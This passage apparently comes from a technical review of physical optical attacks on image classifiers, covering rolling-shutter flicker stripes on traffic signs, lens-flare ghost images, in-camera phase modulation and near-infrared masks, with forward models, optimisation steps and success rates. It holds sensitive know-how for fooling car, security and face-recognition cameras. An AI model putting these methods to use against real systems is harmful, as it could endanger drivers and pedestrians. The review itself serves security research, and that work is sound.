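The ranking reverses if L2 is the measure of visibility. The L2 version had 239 successes with an average L2 change of 6.4. At that size of change, the Delta E version would have had about 203 successes (52 per cent), based on interpolating between its results at thresholds of 5 and 7. At least for faint patterns, then, each loss gets more successes than the other when its own measure is used to judge visibility. The choice should therefore depend on which measure better predicts what people notice, which this experiment did not test because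 it had no human observers. The sum of the two losses gives almost the same results as Delta E alone, probably because Delta E dominates the combined gradient.

### The rooster that becomes a hen

In the football photograph, the target's strongest rival was "lampshade", a closely related class, and the original label had almost disappeared. *CAPAA* describes this as a general problem of targeted attacks. For example, a classifier might label a teddy bear "hen" under a pattern meant for "rooster". The pattern has made the bear resemble a bird but not specifically a rooster, so a small capture error determines which of the two labels it gets.

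The proposed remedy divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, so the target needs a larger logit lead to reach the same loss. If the target had to reach 90 per cent at T = 2, it would need a lead of at least 4.4 instead of 2.2. In the printed algorithm, however, the 0.9 test uses ordinary probabilities, and the temperature affects only the gradient.

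The effect on the gradient is more complicated than the explanation in *CAPAA* suggests. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, for example, "rooster" might lead "hen" by 5 and each of the other 998 classes by 10.

| Temperature | Probability of "rooster" | Size of the gradient on "rooster" | Hen's share of the gradient on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.995% | 0.0001 | 96% |
| 1 | 95% | 0.05 | 13% |
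| 2 | 13% | 0.44 | 1% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes the push towards "rooster" about nine times stronger, so the attack continues long after the push from ordinary cross-entropy would have faded. This helps when attacking several classifiers at once, because those that already give the target label still contribute to the total. But nearly all the push against competing classes now goes to the 998 unrelated ones. A change that makes the picture more like any bird raises both "rooster" and "hen", and at T = 2 it lowers the loss almost as much as a change that raises "rooster" alone.

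A low temperature concentrates the loss on "hen" but leaves almost no gradient. The logit margin pushes down only the strongest rival class, and its gradient stays at full strength until the lead over that rival reaches κ. It therefore looks like the more direct remedy for the problem of roosters and hens.

The claim that a higher temperature separates similar classes after real projection is the researchers' reasoning, and the published experiments do not test it. *CAPAA* says that the temperature changes during optimisation but gives neither its values nor a schedule. Its ablations remove the attention map, which steers the pattern towards the parts of the picture that the classifier relies on, and the joint loss over several classifiers, but they keep the temperature. *VIPA* reuses the temperature loss and varies only the number of camera views.

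### Why a chosen label is harder to reach

If the classifier labels the teddy bear "hen", the targeted attack has failed, but an untargeted attack would have succeeded. With 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack succeeds if any of the 999 wrong labels scores higher than the correct one. A targeted attack succeeds only if one particular wrong label scores higher than all 999 others. Any image that makes a targeted attack succeed would also make an untargeted one succeed, so the targeted attack can never be easier.

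With L2 and a threshold of 5, Huang and Ling succeeded in 95 per cent of untargeted attacks and 61 per cent of targeted ones. Of the 151 targeted attacks that failed, 75 had brought the target into the classifier's top five labels. At a threshold of 11, only 40 targeted attacks failed, and 29 of those had brought the target into the top five. The optimiser had mostly found the right direction but had not given the target enough of a lead over a few competing labels.

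The gap is clearer with the single coloured squares that Huang and Ling projected, which produced a wrong label in 6 of 39 untargeted attacks but the chosen label in none of 390 targeted ones. The squares could lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label, but they rarely raised the probability of a particular wrong label.

How hard a target class is to reach also depends on how different it is from the object. *VIPA* reports success in 75 per cent of untargeted attacks and 32 per cent of targeted ones, but SPAA, CAPAA and VIPA all failed, from various viewpoints, to get a teddy bear classified as "sunscreen". Han and colleagues attribute this to a large gap between the two classes in both appearance and meaning, which small changes to pixels cannot bridge while staying faint and projectable. They did not test this explanation, for example by trying a series of targets increasingly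 different from the bear.

The OPAD results from Gnanasambandam and colleagues allow a rough test of whether attacks succeed more often when the object resembles the target. A teddy bear looks somewhat like "wool", and a mug looks like "whiskey jug". Attacks on those two pairs succeeded 6 times out of 8, while attacks using the same objects and other targets succeeded only once in 24 attempts. The difference is large, but choosing the similar pairs after seeing the results, as was done here, can easily exaggerate it. Resemblance also doesn't explain every success, since the cardigan was classified as a shield and a jug every time. It seems to matter most when the projector can do little to change the object's appearance.

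Even on the similar pairs, the attack succeeded only narrowly. Gnanasambandam and colleagues report an average confidence of 0.22 for "wool" on the teddy bear and 0.34 for "whiskey jug" on the mug. A label can rank first with a probability that low in a classifier with 1,000 classes, but a slightly different photograph could easily change the top label.

In a linear classifier, the target class closest in meaning to the true class may not be the easiest to reach. The attacker has to close the gap between the two classes' logits, and the rate at which light closes it depends on how differently the classes weigh each pixel. Related classes usually start with a smaller gap, but they also weigh many pixels similarly, so each change to the image closes the gap more slowly. Suppose the true class is "book". If "comic book" starts 3 behind and each unit of light gains 0.5, the attack needs 6 units.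 If "pretzel" starts 12 behind and each unit gains 1, the attack needs 12. "Comic book" is easier in this example because its gap is a quarter as large and light closes it half as fast.

Before projecting any adversarial pattern, researchers could use the grey-lit photographs of the teddy bear and the sunscreen to measure the starting gap and the rate at which light closes it.

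## How can a flickering lamp print stripes that people do not see?

Both people and cameras can see a pattern projected onto an object. A flickering lamp instead lights the whole object evenly, and the stripes appear only in the photograph because of how most phone cameras and many car cameras expose their sensors.

These cameras have a rolling shutter. The sensor starts exposing the top row first, the second row a few microseconds later, and so on to the bottom. If the lamp is bright while the top rows collect light and dim while the next rows do, the photograph shows a bright band above a dark one. The bands run along the rows because all the pixels in a row collect light at the same time. If someone holds the phone sideways, the bands turn with it.

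People see only a steady glow, because the eye blends fast changes together. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, put the limit of human perception at 50 to 90 flickers a second. A camera with a global shutter, which exposes all its rows at once, doesn't record bands either, because flicker can only make the whole picture lighter or darker.

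### One number for each row

Sayles and colleagues turned this effect into a short forward model. Suppose a point on the object reflects a share l of the light that reaches it. Room light has strength α, the lamp at full power adds β, and f(t) is the lamp's setting at time t, from 0 to 1. Row y starts its exposure at time t_y and collects light for the exposure time t_e. With a sensor gain of ρ, the pixel in column x of that row records

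i(x, y) = ρ ∫ l(x, y) · (α + β f(t)) dt, from t_y to t_y + t_e

Only f changes during the exposure, so the other terms come out of the integral:

i(x, y) = I_amb(x, y) + I_sig(x, y) · g(y), with g(y) = (1/t_e) ∫ f(t) dt over the same interval

I_amb is the photograph under room light alone, and I_sig is the photograph under the lamp alone at steady full power. The lamp's flicker pattern affects the photograph only through g(y), the lamp's average setting while row y collects light. Each row has one value of g(y) per colour.

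On the light cloth from the earlier examples, room light gives a pixel value of 0.20. If the lamp can add up to 0.40, rows with a g of 0.25 record 0.30 and rows with a g of 0.75 record 0.50. On a dark surface that reflects a tenth as much, the same two bands record 0.03 and 0.05. The object's texture shows through the stripes, so they look like strips of coloured film.

The attacker needs two photographs of the object, one with the lamp off and one with it fully on, whereas OPAD needed six and PCNet about 500. Subtracting the lamp-off photograph from the lamp-on one gives I_sig, so the attacker doesn't need to darken the room. The lamp also needs no alignment, because the timing alone determines where the stripes fall.

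Cameras apply a brightness curve, so the program undoes the curve before adding the room light and the lamp light, then reapplies it. In their simulations, Sayles and colleagues set the average pixel to 85 out of 255 with the lamp off and 160 with it fully on, to match their physical set-up. With a curve exponent of 2.2, the lamp gave about three times as much light as the room did, so people would certainly notice it even if they did not see the stripes.

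### Long exposures erase the pattern

Neighbouring rows collect light during almost the same period. On a phone that starts a new row every 10 microseconds, an exposure of 1/2000 of a second lasts for 50 row intervals, so each row averages 50 of the lamp's settings and shares 49 of them with the next row. At 1/100 of a second, each row averages 1,000 settings and shares 999, so narrow stripes blur into an even brightness.

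*SEOYUN* (2026), a proposal for stopping AI glasses from reading exam papers, gives formulas for a lamp whose brightness follows a sine wave. If the lamp has frequency f and the sensor takes time t_r per row, the stripes repeat every 1/(f · t_r) rows. An exposure of length t_e multiplies their contrast by the absolute value of sin(πft_e)/(πft_e). The table applies both formulas to the phone, with 10 microseconds per row, and gives the share of the contrast that remains.

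| Lamp frequency | Stripes repeat every | 1/2000 s | 1/750 s | 1/250 s | 1/100 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 667 Hz | 150 rows | 83% | 12% | 10% | 4% |
| 167 Hz | 600 rows | 99% | 92% | 41% | 17% |
| 67 Hz | 1,500 rows | 100% | 99% | 89% | 41% |

Broad stripes still show up at longer exposures, but a photograph of 3,000 rows fits only two of the broadest, and some people would see the lamp flicker at 67 Hz. The stripes must therefore be wide enough to show up at the camera's exposure but narrow enough that the lamp flickers too fast for people to see.

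That second limit casts some doubt on the word "invisible". The signal that Sayles and colleagues compute lasts as long as one photograph, about 31 milliseconds, and repeats about 33 times a second. The lamp's individual settings change far too fast for anyone to see. But if the first half of the signal is brighter on average than the second, the lamp also flickers at about 33 Hz, which people can see. Nothing in the optimisation prevents this. Sayles and colleagues report no test with human observers, and neither do Guo and colleagues, who suggest one as future work.

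### Computing the lamp's signal

The phone in the experiments took pictures with 3,024 rows, and the program used versions a twelfth as high. Changing the lamp within a group of 12 rows would therefore gain almost nothing, so the lamp holds each setting for 120 microseconds. At an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, the signal has 257 settings per colour, or 771 numbers in all, compared with 196,608 in a projection pattern from Huang and Ling's attack.

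The optimisation uses EOT, and each round has seven steps:

1. Convert the free variables into lamp settings between 0 and 1 with the tanh function.
2. Shift the signal by a random amount, because the attacker doesn't know when the camera will take the picture. Settings pushed off the end reappear at the start.
3. Average the signal over each row's exposure to get g.
4. Rotate, flip, move or enlarge both photographs at random, and vary the room light by up to 20 per cent.
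5. Combine the photographs and g into a predicted picture.
6. Distort each colour at random, multiplying it by 0.7 to 1.3 and shifting it by up to 0.2, to allow for differences between the lamp's colours and the camera's.
7. Compute the cross-entropy to the target label and update the variables with the Adam optimiser.

The program has to transform the object (step 4) before adding the stripes (step 5), because the stripes' position and width depend only on time. Turning a mug doesn't turn the stripes, and bringing it closer doesn't widen them.

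When Sayles and colleagues tried to optimise one signal for a wide range of room light, the optimisation failed to converge. They instead prepared separate signals for different light levels and exposure times, and switched to the one that matched the conditions. An attacker who switches signals this way has to know or guess the victim camera's exposure.

### The price of using stripes

A stripe is imprecise because it changes every pixel in its row together. The four-pixel classifier from the first section, with the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄ + 0.9, illustrates this limitation. Suppose the first two pixels form the upper row of a picture, the other two form the lower row, and all four reflect equally.

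The clean picture scores 0.4. An attacker who can set each pixel separately can bring the score to zero by changing every pixel by 0.05. With stripes, brightening the upper row by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.3 through the second pixel but raises it by 0.2 through the first, a net drop of 0.1. Brightening the lower row by 0.1 also gives a net drop of 0.1. To bring the score to zero, the lamp has to brighten all four pixels by 0.2, four times the change needed with separate control.

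The attack has no perturbation budget, so the lamp can swing between off and full power and the photograph can look absurd, as long as nobody sees it before the classifier processes it. A person who checked the camera's pictures would notice the garish stripes at once.

The lack of fine control also restricts the choice of target, and Sayles and colleagues found that they could not pick targets at random. Instead they used "affinity targeting". For each object they ran a short untargeted attack, looked at which wrong labels gained the most, discarded those close in meaning to the right one, and kept the ten most promising. For a coffee mug, they excluded "cup" but kept "perfume".

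They then simulated attacks on ResNet-101, a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table summarises the seven targets listed for each object in their supplement. Each success rate is an average over 200 random views and all possible timing offsets.

| Object | Easiest target | Hardest of the seven | Average of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee mug | Perfume, 99% | Pill bottle, 23% | 84% |
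| Teddy bear | Tennis ball, 92% | Wooden spoon, 62% | 72% |
| Street sign | Monitor, 99% | Bubble, 26% | 62% |
| Football | Pinwheel, 96% | Thimble, 10% | 53% |
| Rifle | Bow, 76% | Space bar, 17% | 51% |

The average over all 35 pairs is 64 per cent, but the method had already picked these targets as promising. A label chosen without that search would usually do much worse.

### The mug that became perfume

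In the physical tests, two coloured LED lamps lit a real mug, and the attack aimed to make the classifier label it "perfume". At exposures of 1/750 of a second or shorter, the classifier gave that label to about 94 per cent of the photographs, with an average confidence of 67 per cent. The success rate fell at longer exposures, and the attack stopped working beyond 1/250 of a second.

Changing the camera's angle and distance lowered the attack's success rate. Sayles and colleagues report success in 84 per cent of 167 photographs at an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, and in 72 per cent of 194 photographs at 1/750. With a second object and the target "whistle", the rate was 79 per cent. The classifier correctly labelled all the comparison photographs taken without the attack.

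The often-quoted 84 per cent success rate comes from a favourable case. The mug was the easiest of the five simulated objects to attack, and "perfume" was its easiest target. Even for this pair, success fell from 99 per cent in simulation to 84 per cent in reality, so a pair that reached only 50 or 60 per cent in simulation might rarely work with a real lamp.

Success also rose with the lamp's share of the total light. In simulation, the attack kept working until the object filled only about a tenth of the picture. At short exposures, ordinary lamps on mains power can also add stripes, which Sayles and colleagues suggest including in the forward model.

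The attack needs both dim surroundings and a short exposure, which may be the most serious obstacle in practice. Sayles and colleagues expect an attacker to use the lamp in a dim room, where it dominates, for example against a smart doorbell. But a camera that sets its own exposure keeps the shutter open longer in dim light. A phone might choose 1/50 of a second indoors. Even if the lamp made the scene four times as bright, the camera would shorten the exposure only to about 1/200, still too long for the attack on the mug. In bright daylight, the camera uses a short exposure, but sunlight overpowers the lamp. The viewpoint tests used fixed exposures of 1/2000 and 1/750, so they don't show how often a camera on automatic would be vulnerable.

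### When any failure will do

Other researchers have used stripes against systems where the attacker doesn't need a particular wrong label. *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) describes a model that predicts the size of the distortions from camera settings and surrounding conditions. Its attack stopped SSD, a program that finds and labels objects, from detecting up to 75 per cent of the objects in video frames. The frames came from existing datasets and had recorded stripe patterns laid over them, so the figure does not measure how often the attack would work on a live camera.

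Face recognition systems seem easy to attack this way. In *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied the brightness of the room's LED lighting. This prevented three face detectors from finding a face in 97.67, 100 and 100 per cent of attempts. In a separate attack, three face verification models failed every time to match a person with their own picture. Both attacks were untargeted, so the results don't show that stripes could make one person pass for another.

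In *AdvLIM-LD* (2025), Jiang, Wang and colleagues attacked software that finds lane markings. They computed stripes to disrupt both the final output and the image features that several types of lane detector rely on. In simulation, the stripes lowered average accuracy by 74.64 per cent across four types of detector, and by 55.37 per cent when stripes computed for one type were used on another. In physical tests, accuracy fell by more than 80 per cent on the models for which they had computed the stripes.

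### Holding the stripes still on a traffic sign

A car's camera records the same sign in dozens of frames. If the sign's label keeps changing, the driving software can treat the sign recognition as faulty and hand control to the driver. Guo and colleagues therefore tried to produce the same wrong label for as long as the sign was in view. They found two reasons why a repeated lamp signal fails to do this.

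The first is a mismatch between the lamp's timing and the camera's. Suppose a camera starts a frame every 33.3 milliseconds but takes only 31 milliseconds to capture it, at 30 microseconds per row. If the lamp repeats a 31-millisecond signal without a pause, each frame starts 2.3 milliseconds later in the signal than the one before. The stripes then move up by about 78 rows per frame and cross the whole picture in under half a second. A pause of 2.3 milliseconds after each repetition keeps them in place.

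Even when the rhythm matches, the position of the stripes depends on when the lamp started, and different positions can produce different wrong labels. To control the position, Guo and colleagues placed a sensor on the camera's power cable that detected the start of each frame. An attacker would need an accomplice to fit the sensor inside the victim's car, and someone with that access could tamper with the camera more directly. Sayles and colleagues had obtained a chosen label without knowing the timing, but only after searching for a target that suited the object.

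The second problem is that the car moves. With the lens and sensor in these tests, a sign 75 centimetres high covers about 100 rows from 30 metres away and 300 rows from 10 metres. The stripes keep their width in the picture, so more of them fall on the sign as the car approaches. Guo and colleagues measured from the roadside how far away the car was, and stretched the signal to fit the sign.

They tested the system, GhostStripe, on a stop sign outdoors in daytime, with a car driving at about 10 kilometres an hour and a camera exposure of 1/1000 of a second. The table covers attacks in which the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, and it gives average shares of frames except where it gives a minimum. "Same wrong label" means the most frequent wrong label, or "priority road" where the researchers chose that target.

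| Control of the lamp | Any wrong label | Same wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in the method of Sayles and colleagues | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| Stripe position matched, car's movement ignored | 48.2% | 35.3% |
| Rhythm matched, movement followed, position unknown | 81.5% | About 50% |
| Rhythm, position and movement all matched | At least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% |

Timing the flicker more than doubled the share of frames with one stable wrong label, even without the sensor in the car. The headline figures of 94 and 97 per cent come from the best single runs of the last two versions. The version that needs no access to the car produced one stable wrong label in only about half the frames on average.

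Stripes worked better on some signs than on others. From a fixed distance of 16 metres, the untargeted attack changed the classifier's label for a stop sign in 89.8 per cent of frames, but for a yield sign in only 54.8 per cent. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the yield sign's distinctive triangular shape, which horizontal stripes can't hide.

They also computed signals using only the classifier's outputs. Their search method works best with fewer than about 30 variables, so they limited the pattern to between 5 and 10 stripes of equal width. The effect of this limit depended on the pair of signs. It did little harm when the stop sign was to be read as "priority road", where average success on the road was 82.4 per cent. But when the goal was to turn an 80 km/h sign into "stop", success fell from 99.6 per cent with full knowledge of the classifier to 10.9 per cent without it.

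#### How much of the sign one exposure covers

Guo and colleagues varied the exposure in a one-tenth-scale laboratory model. Their results are easier to understand when the exposure is compared with the height of the sign in the picture. The table makes this comparison for a 75-centimetre sign, using the camera's 30 microseconds per row.

| Exposure | Rows averaged | Share of sign at 10 m | At 17.5 m | At 30 m | Targeted attack |
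|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/750 s | 44 | 15% | 26% | 44% | Worked at all distances |
| 1/500 s | 67 | 22% | 39% | 67% | Worked only within 17.5 m |
| 1/250 s | 133 | 44% | 78% | 133% | Failed at all distances |

The targeted attack stopped working when one exposure covered roughly two fifths of the sign, though at 44 per cent it worked in one case and failed in another. An untargeted attack tolerates more blur, and with an exposure of 1/250 of a second the classifier still gave wrong labels at short distances.

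A distant sign is harder to attack, even with a powerful lamp, because fewer image rows cover it and the same exposure blurs a larger part of it. On the road, the version with full timing produced the target label in 46.7 per cent of frames when the sign first came into the camera's view, but in more than 80 per cent within 25 metres of the sign.

Guo and colleagues argue that car cameras normally need exposures shorter than 1/500 of a second to avoid motion blur, which would leave them open to this attack. That is plausible in daylight, but stronger daylight also weakened the attack in the laboratory. They found no clear effect of speed, but tested only up to about 30 kilometres an hour.

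#### Would unstable labels give the attack away?

*Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the work with an alarm that goes off when a sign's label varies too much over 45 frames. The fully timed attack evaded the alarm in 73.3 per cent of runs when it was set to give false warnings in less than 0.2 per cent of normal cases. The version with an unknown stripe position evaded it in 55.6 per cent of runs at a similar setting, and attacks without timing control hardly ever did.

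A stricter alarm, with a false warning rate of 5.3 per cent, also caught about 70 per cent of the fully timed runs. But it would wrongly flag one sign in 19, so its value depends on how many false warnings drivers will tolerate.

Guo and colleagues also tried to stop the software from finding the sign at all. They tested this only in simulation, where hiding the sign required shorter exposures and distances than changing its label. On a second camera, wider-angle lenses weakened the original attack because they make the sign smaller in the picture, as expected from the row comparison.

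### Attacks that need a long exposure

Two newer methods work best under the conditions that erase stripes. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) mounted a spinning display of infrared LEDs in front of a traffic sign. The camera records the complete pattern only if its exposure lasts at least one full turn. At 30 turns a second, the exposure would have to be at least 1/30 of a second, so the method suits dusk and night, when cameras use longer exposures.

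In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) aimed pulses of light at cameras that combine several exposures of different lengths into one picture. The longer exposures generally catch more of the pulses, so the exposures no longer match and the camera combines them badly. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames were extremely dark compared with those taken under steady light. The attack doesn't require exact synchronisation with the camera, but it spoils the picture instead of steering a classifier towards a chosen label.

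## What changes when the light enters the lens or is infrared?

A projector aimed at an object can change the camera's image only to the extent that the object reflects the projected light, and people nearby can see the pattern. Researchers have avoided one or both of these drawbacks by sending light straight into the lens, altering the light inside the camera, or using infrared light, which some cameras record but people can't see.

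### Patterns in lens flare

*GhostImage* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2020) points a projector at the camera and uses lens flare to put a pattern over an object in the photograph. Without flare, the projector would appear only where it stands, so it would have to stand in front of the object and hide it. A small part of any bright light bounces between the glass elements of a lens before it reaches the sensor and forms faint polygons, called ghosts, elsewhere in the picture. An ordinary lamp produces ghosts of a single colour, but Man and colleagues found that light from many projector pixels can enter the same ghost, which then contains a small picture. In one demonstration the picture was of a stop sign, and an object detector reported a stop sign that did not exist.

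The ghost lies on the line through the light source and the centre of the photograph. If A is the position of the source in the photograph and O is the centre, the ghost is at

G = O − (A − O)/r

where r is a constant for each ghost of a given lens. In a photograph 1,280 pixels wide, a projector at horizontal position 1,240 is 600 pixels right of the centre. With r = 2, its ghost is 300 pixels left of the centre, at 340. The formula also works for a source just outside the frame, so a ghost can appear in a photograph that doesn't show the projector.

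Because this light never hits the object, the object's colour no longer limits the attack. A ghost adds as much light over black paint as over white. OPAD needed a separate colour-mixing matrix for every pixel, but Man and colleagues needed only one for the whole ghost, which they fitted to 100 random colours. In their fit, blue light came through 1.6 times as strongly as red or green, so the patterns their program computed were bluish.

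Automatic exposure also helps the attacker. A projector can only add light, but the camera responds to the extra light by cutting its exposure, which darkens the whole photograph. The forward model includes this effect:

y = γ (ρ I H c + x), with γ = E / (E + I)

Here x is the object's usual pixel value, c is the colour sent to the projector (scaled to a fixed brightness), and H is the colour matrix. I and E are the amounts of projector and ambient light at the camera, and ρ is a measured constant.

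In the laboratory, E was about 300 lux and I about 400, so γ was 0.43. An object pixel with a value of 0.60 would drop to 0.26. Raising the projector's light to 1,200 lux would lower the pixel's value to 0.12 but make the ghost only 40 per cent brighter. A stronger projector therefore helps mainly by darkening the object behind the ghost.

#### Fewer pixels with every metre

The part of the projector's beam that forms a ghost has a fixed area, 0.0156 square centimetres for the main camera in these tests. The beam spreads with distance, so the number of projector pixels that fit into that area falls with the square of the distance. A ghost of 32 by 32 pixels at one metre becomes 16 by 16 at two metres, a quarter as many pixels.

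By the same rule, the ghost would have about 11 by 11 pixels at three metres, 8 by 8 at four and 6 by 6 at five. Man and colleagues used coarser patterns at these distances, so their results there may understate what the projector could do.

The researchers first tested an attacker who knows the camera but not the classifier. This attacker shrinks a picture of the desired traffic sign to fit the ghost and projects it, either onto an empty background to create a sign or over a real sign to alter it. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the classifier returned the desired sign. "File" means that they added the shrunken picture to an image file, without any optics.

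| Distance | Pattern | Create, file | Create, real | Alter, file | Alter, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 32 × 32 | 98 | 41 | 95 | 33 |
| 2 m | 16 × 16 | 98 | 36 | 88 | 33 |
| 3 m | 8 × 8 | 80 | 34 | 67 | 34 |
| 4 m | 4 × 4 | 36 | 15 | 28 | 10 |
| 5 m | 2 × 2 | 14 | 10 | 13 | 0 |

At one and two metres, the patterns were detailed enough, since they nearly always worked when applied digitally, and the losses came from distortion in the projector and camera. At five metres, even the undistorted pattern was too coarse. Attempts to create a sign from four or five metres succeeded about as often as random guessing, which would be right 12.5 per cent of the time because the classifier had only eight sign classes.

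An attacker who also knows the classifier's weights can do much better. Man and colleagues divided the ghost into blocks and optimised the colour of each block through the forward model, using a logit-margin loss and random noise. They penalised negative values more heavily than positive ones, because a projector can't emit negative light. They set no perturbation budget, since people don't normally look at the pictures in such systems.

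With this knowledge, attackers could create a sign every time at one metre, and their success rate fell only a little with distance. Altering a sign was harder, especially at three metres or more, because the real sign remained visible under the ghost and the two did not line up perfectly. Altering a sign still worked far more often than it did without knowledge of the classifier.

Outdoors, at about four metres, the altering attack never succeeded at noon, but it succeeded in 51 per cent of attempts at dusk and 43 per cent at night. At dusk and at night, it always succeeded in turning a stop sign into a yield, added-lane or pedestrian sign, so given these averages it must have failed on most other pairs of signs.

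The results were worse on a second camera with a simpler lens. Attempts to create a sign succeeded 75, 46, 34 and 13 per cent of the time at one, two, three and four metres. That camera's ghosts contained fewer pixels, its automatic exposure was off, and the researchers reused the first camera's forward model. Because these differences occurred together, the test can't show how much automatic exposure contributes.

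Having only eight signs as labels also makes the attack easier. In simulated attacks on Inception v3, which has 1,000 classes, targeted attacks nearly always worked with patterns of 15 by 15 blocks or finer, but the success rate dropped sharply at 10 by 10. The distance rule gives 15 by 15 pixels at just over two metres with the main camera and projector. Untargeted attacks needed far less detail. A single block of colour changed the label in half of the simulated cases, and 3 by 3 blocks always did. Ghosts of 3 by 3 pixels also changed the labels of all six pictures that Man and colleagues showed to a home security camera from one metre away.

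The ghost has to cover the object almost completely, so if the camera is on a moving car, the projector must follow its lens. Man and colleagues assume an attacker can do this. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (*Invisible Reflections*, 2024) consider tracking the lens a major obstacle, because vibration and the car's motion make it hard to know where the lens is at any moment.

### Delaying light inside the camera

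In *Light Lies*, Kim, Kim and Song (2021) placed a spatial light modulator between the camera lens and the sensor, without adding any light. The modulator is a small screen whose pixels delay light slightly instead of dimming it, which changes the light's phase.

The modulator sits in the Fourier plane, where a lens has sorted the light by spatial frequency. Light that carries broad shading passes near the centre of this plane, and light that carries fine detail passes further out. The forward model has three steps:

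1. H(u) = e^(iφ(u)) inside the aperture and 0 outside it, where φ(u) is the delay at position u.
2. h is the Fourier transform of H.
3. The photograph is the undisturbed picture convolved with |h|².

|h|² describes the small smudge that the camera records for a single point of light. The delays change the shape of this smudge, and convolution replaces every point in the picture with the same smudge. Suppose the smudge moves 10 per cent of each point's light one pixel to the right. An edge blurs, but an evenly coloured wall looks the same, because each pixel gains from its left neighbour what it loses to its right one. The attack can therefore alter edges and textures but not the colour of a plain surface.

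The loss has two parts, and the program minimises their difference:

λ ‖X_φ − X‖₂ − cross-entropy

The first part measures how far the altered picture X_φ is from the original X, and the second measures the classifier's error on the true label. The program chooses the weight λ separately for each picture, starting at 0.01. If 150 steps don't produce a wrong label, it divides λ by ten and tries again, down to 0.000001.

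Kim and colleagues simulated the attack on 1,000 photographs.

| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.6% | 33.4% |
| VGG-16 | 84.0% | 26.0% |
| MobileNetV3 | 86.0% | 32.3% |

The average signal-to-noise ratio was 33 to 35 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of four to six brightness steps out of 255. Random delays that disturbed the picture by about the same amount lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points.

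Leaving about 30 per cent of the labels correct is a weak result for an untargeted attack with full knowledge of the classifier. The penalty on visible change doesn't explain it, because accuracy on VGG-16 was already down to 27 per cent at a λ of 0.0001, and reducing λ further made little difference. Either 150 steps were too few, or the modulator can't produce a smudge that changes the remaining labels.

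In the hardware test, the camera photographed ten real objects, including a paintbrush, a ruler and a ping-pong ball. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 recognised all ten without the attack and none with it. The attack's delays to the light stayed within about half a radian, less than a tenth of a wavelength. Kim and colleagues also used the modulator to simulate ordinary lens faults, such as poor focus and astigmatism, that affected picture quality about as much as the attack did. With these faults, ResNet-50 still recognised all ten objects and VGG-16 recognised nine.

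The perfect score is surprising because the program stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves little margin. If each attack succeeded about 63 per cent of the time, as the simulation implies for ResNet-50, all ten would succeed only about once in 100 tries. The ten objects were probably easier to fool the classifier with than the average photograph. For example, the classifier gave "paintbrush" only 31 per cent confidence before the attack.

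An outsider cannot carry out this attack on an ordinary phone or car camera because these cameras have no modulator. Kim and colleagues consider an attacker who takes over the computer controlling equipment that already contains one, such as some microscopes and holographic systems. Such an attacker might also be able to alter the image files directly, which would be easier.

### Light that only the camera records

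People see light with wavelengths up to about 760 nanometres, while the silicon sensors in cameras respond up to about 1,000. Most cameras therefore have a filter that blocks infrared light, but manufacturers leave it out of some car and security cameras to improve their view at night. Sato and colleagues explain that infrared light appears in a false colour in these cameras, usually purple or magenta, because it passes through the red, green and blue filters over the sensor's pixels.

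Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, used this effect to make classifiers give traffic signs wrong labels chosen in advance. They shone an infrared lamp at a sign through a transparent sheet printed with dark squares. The squares blocked the infrared light from parts of the sign, so the camera recorded a mosaic of tinted and untinted blocks, while a person saw the normal sign.

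Their forward model is short. For each colour channel c of a point under infrared light,

IR_c = VIS_c + ρ_c × VIS_red

VIS is the normal pixel value. The factor ρ_c is largest for red and shrinks as ambient light increases, and Zimmer and colleagues measured it at 100 to 6,000 lux. With invented factors of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, red paint with the values (0.60, 0.10, 0.10) would become (0.90, 0.22, 0.28). The paint gains some blue, which a visible projector could hardly achieve because red paint absorbs visible blue light. But the attacker can't choose how much blue to add. At each point, this method allows only the normal colour or the tinted one, whereas a projector can produce a range of colours.

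The formula also assumes that paint reflects infrared the way it reflects red, which may not be true. To check the model, Zimmer and colleagues photographed signs with and without the lamp and ran the attack on 50 such pairs. The attack worked on every pair with the real infrared photographs and on 88 to 94 per cent with the simulated ones, so the model underestimated how often the attack works.

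The attacker needs only the classifier's output probabilities. A random search moves some of the squares and keeps the change if it improves the margin between the labels. The table gives simulated success rates for a lamp of fixed power against a classifier for 43 German signs.

| Ambient light | Speed limit read as 20 | Stop sign read as a chosen speed limit | Any sign, any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
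| 10 lux | 96% | 76% | 95% |
| 1,000 lux | 96% | 73% | 95% |
| 2,000 lux | 92% | 69% | 94% |
| 3,000 lux | 81% | 57% | 89% |
| 4,000 lux | 41% | 15% | 68% |

Changing one speed limit into another was easier than changing a stop sign into a speed limit, probably because speed signs differ only in their digits.

For the physical tests, Zimmer and colleagues placed the lamp two metres from a sign and the camera about four metres away, in ambient light of 1,000 lux. They used EOT to allow for changes in angle, distance, brightness and alignment. With ten patterns for each goal, every attack on the classifier worked indoors. Outdoors, the success rate was 90 per cent for making a speed limit look lower, 80 per cent for making it look higher, and 100 per cent for making a stop sign look like a speed limit. From a car moving at 10 or 30 kilometres an hour, the attacks caused the intended error in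 84 to 99 per cent of frames.

These physical rates are higher than some of the simulated ones, probably because the physical tests used one representative pair of signs for each targeted goal. The light was also far weaker than on a sunny day.

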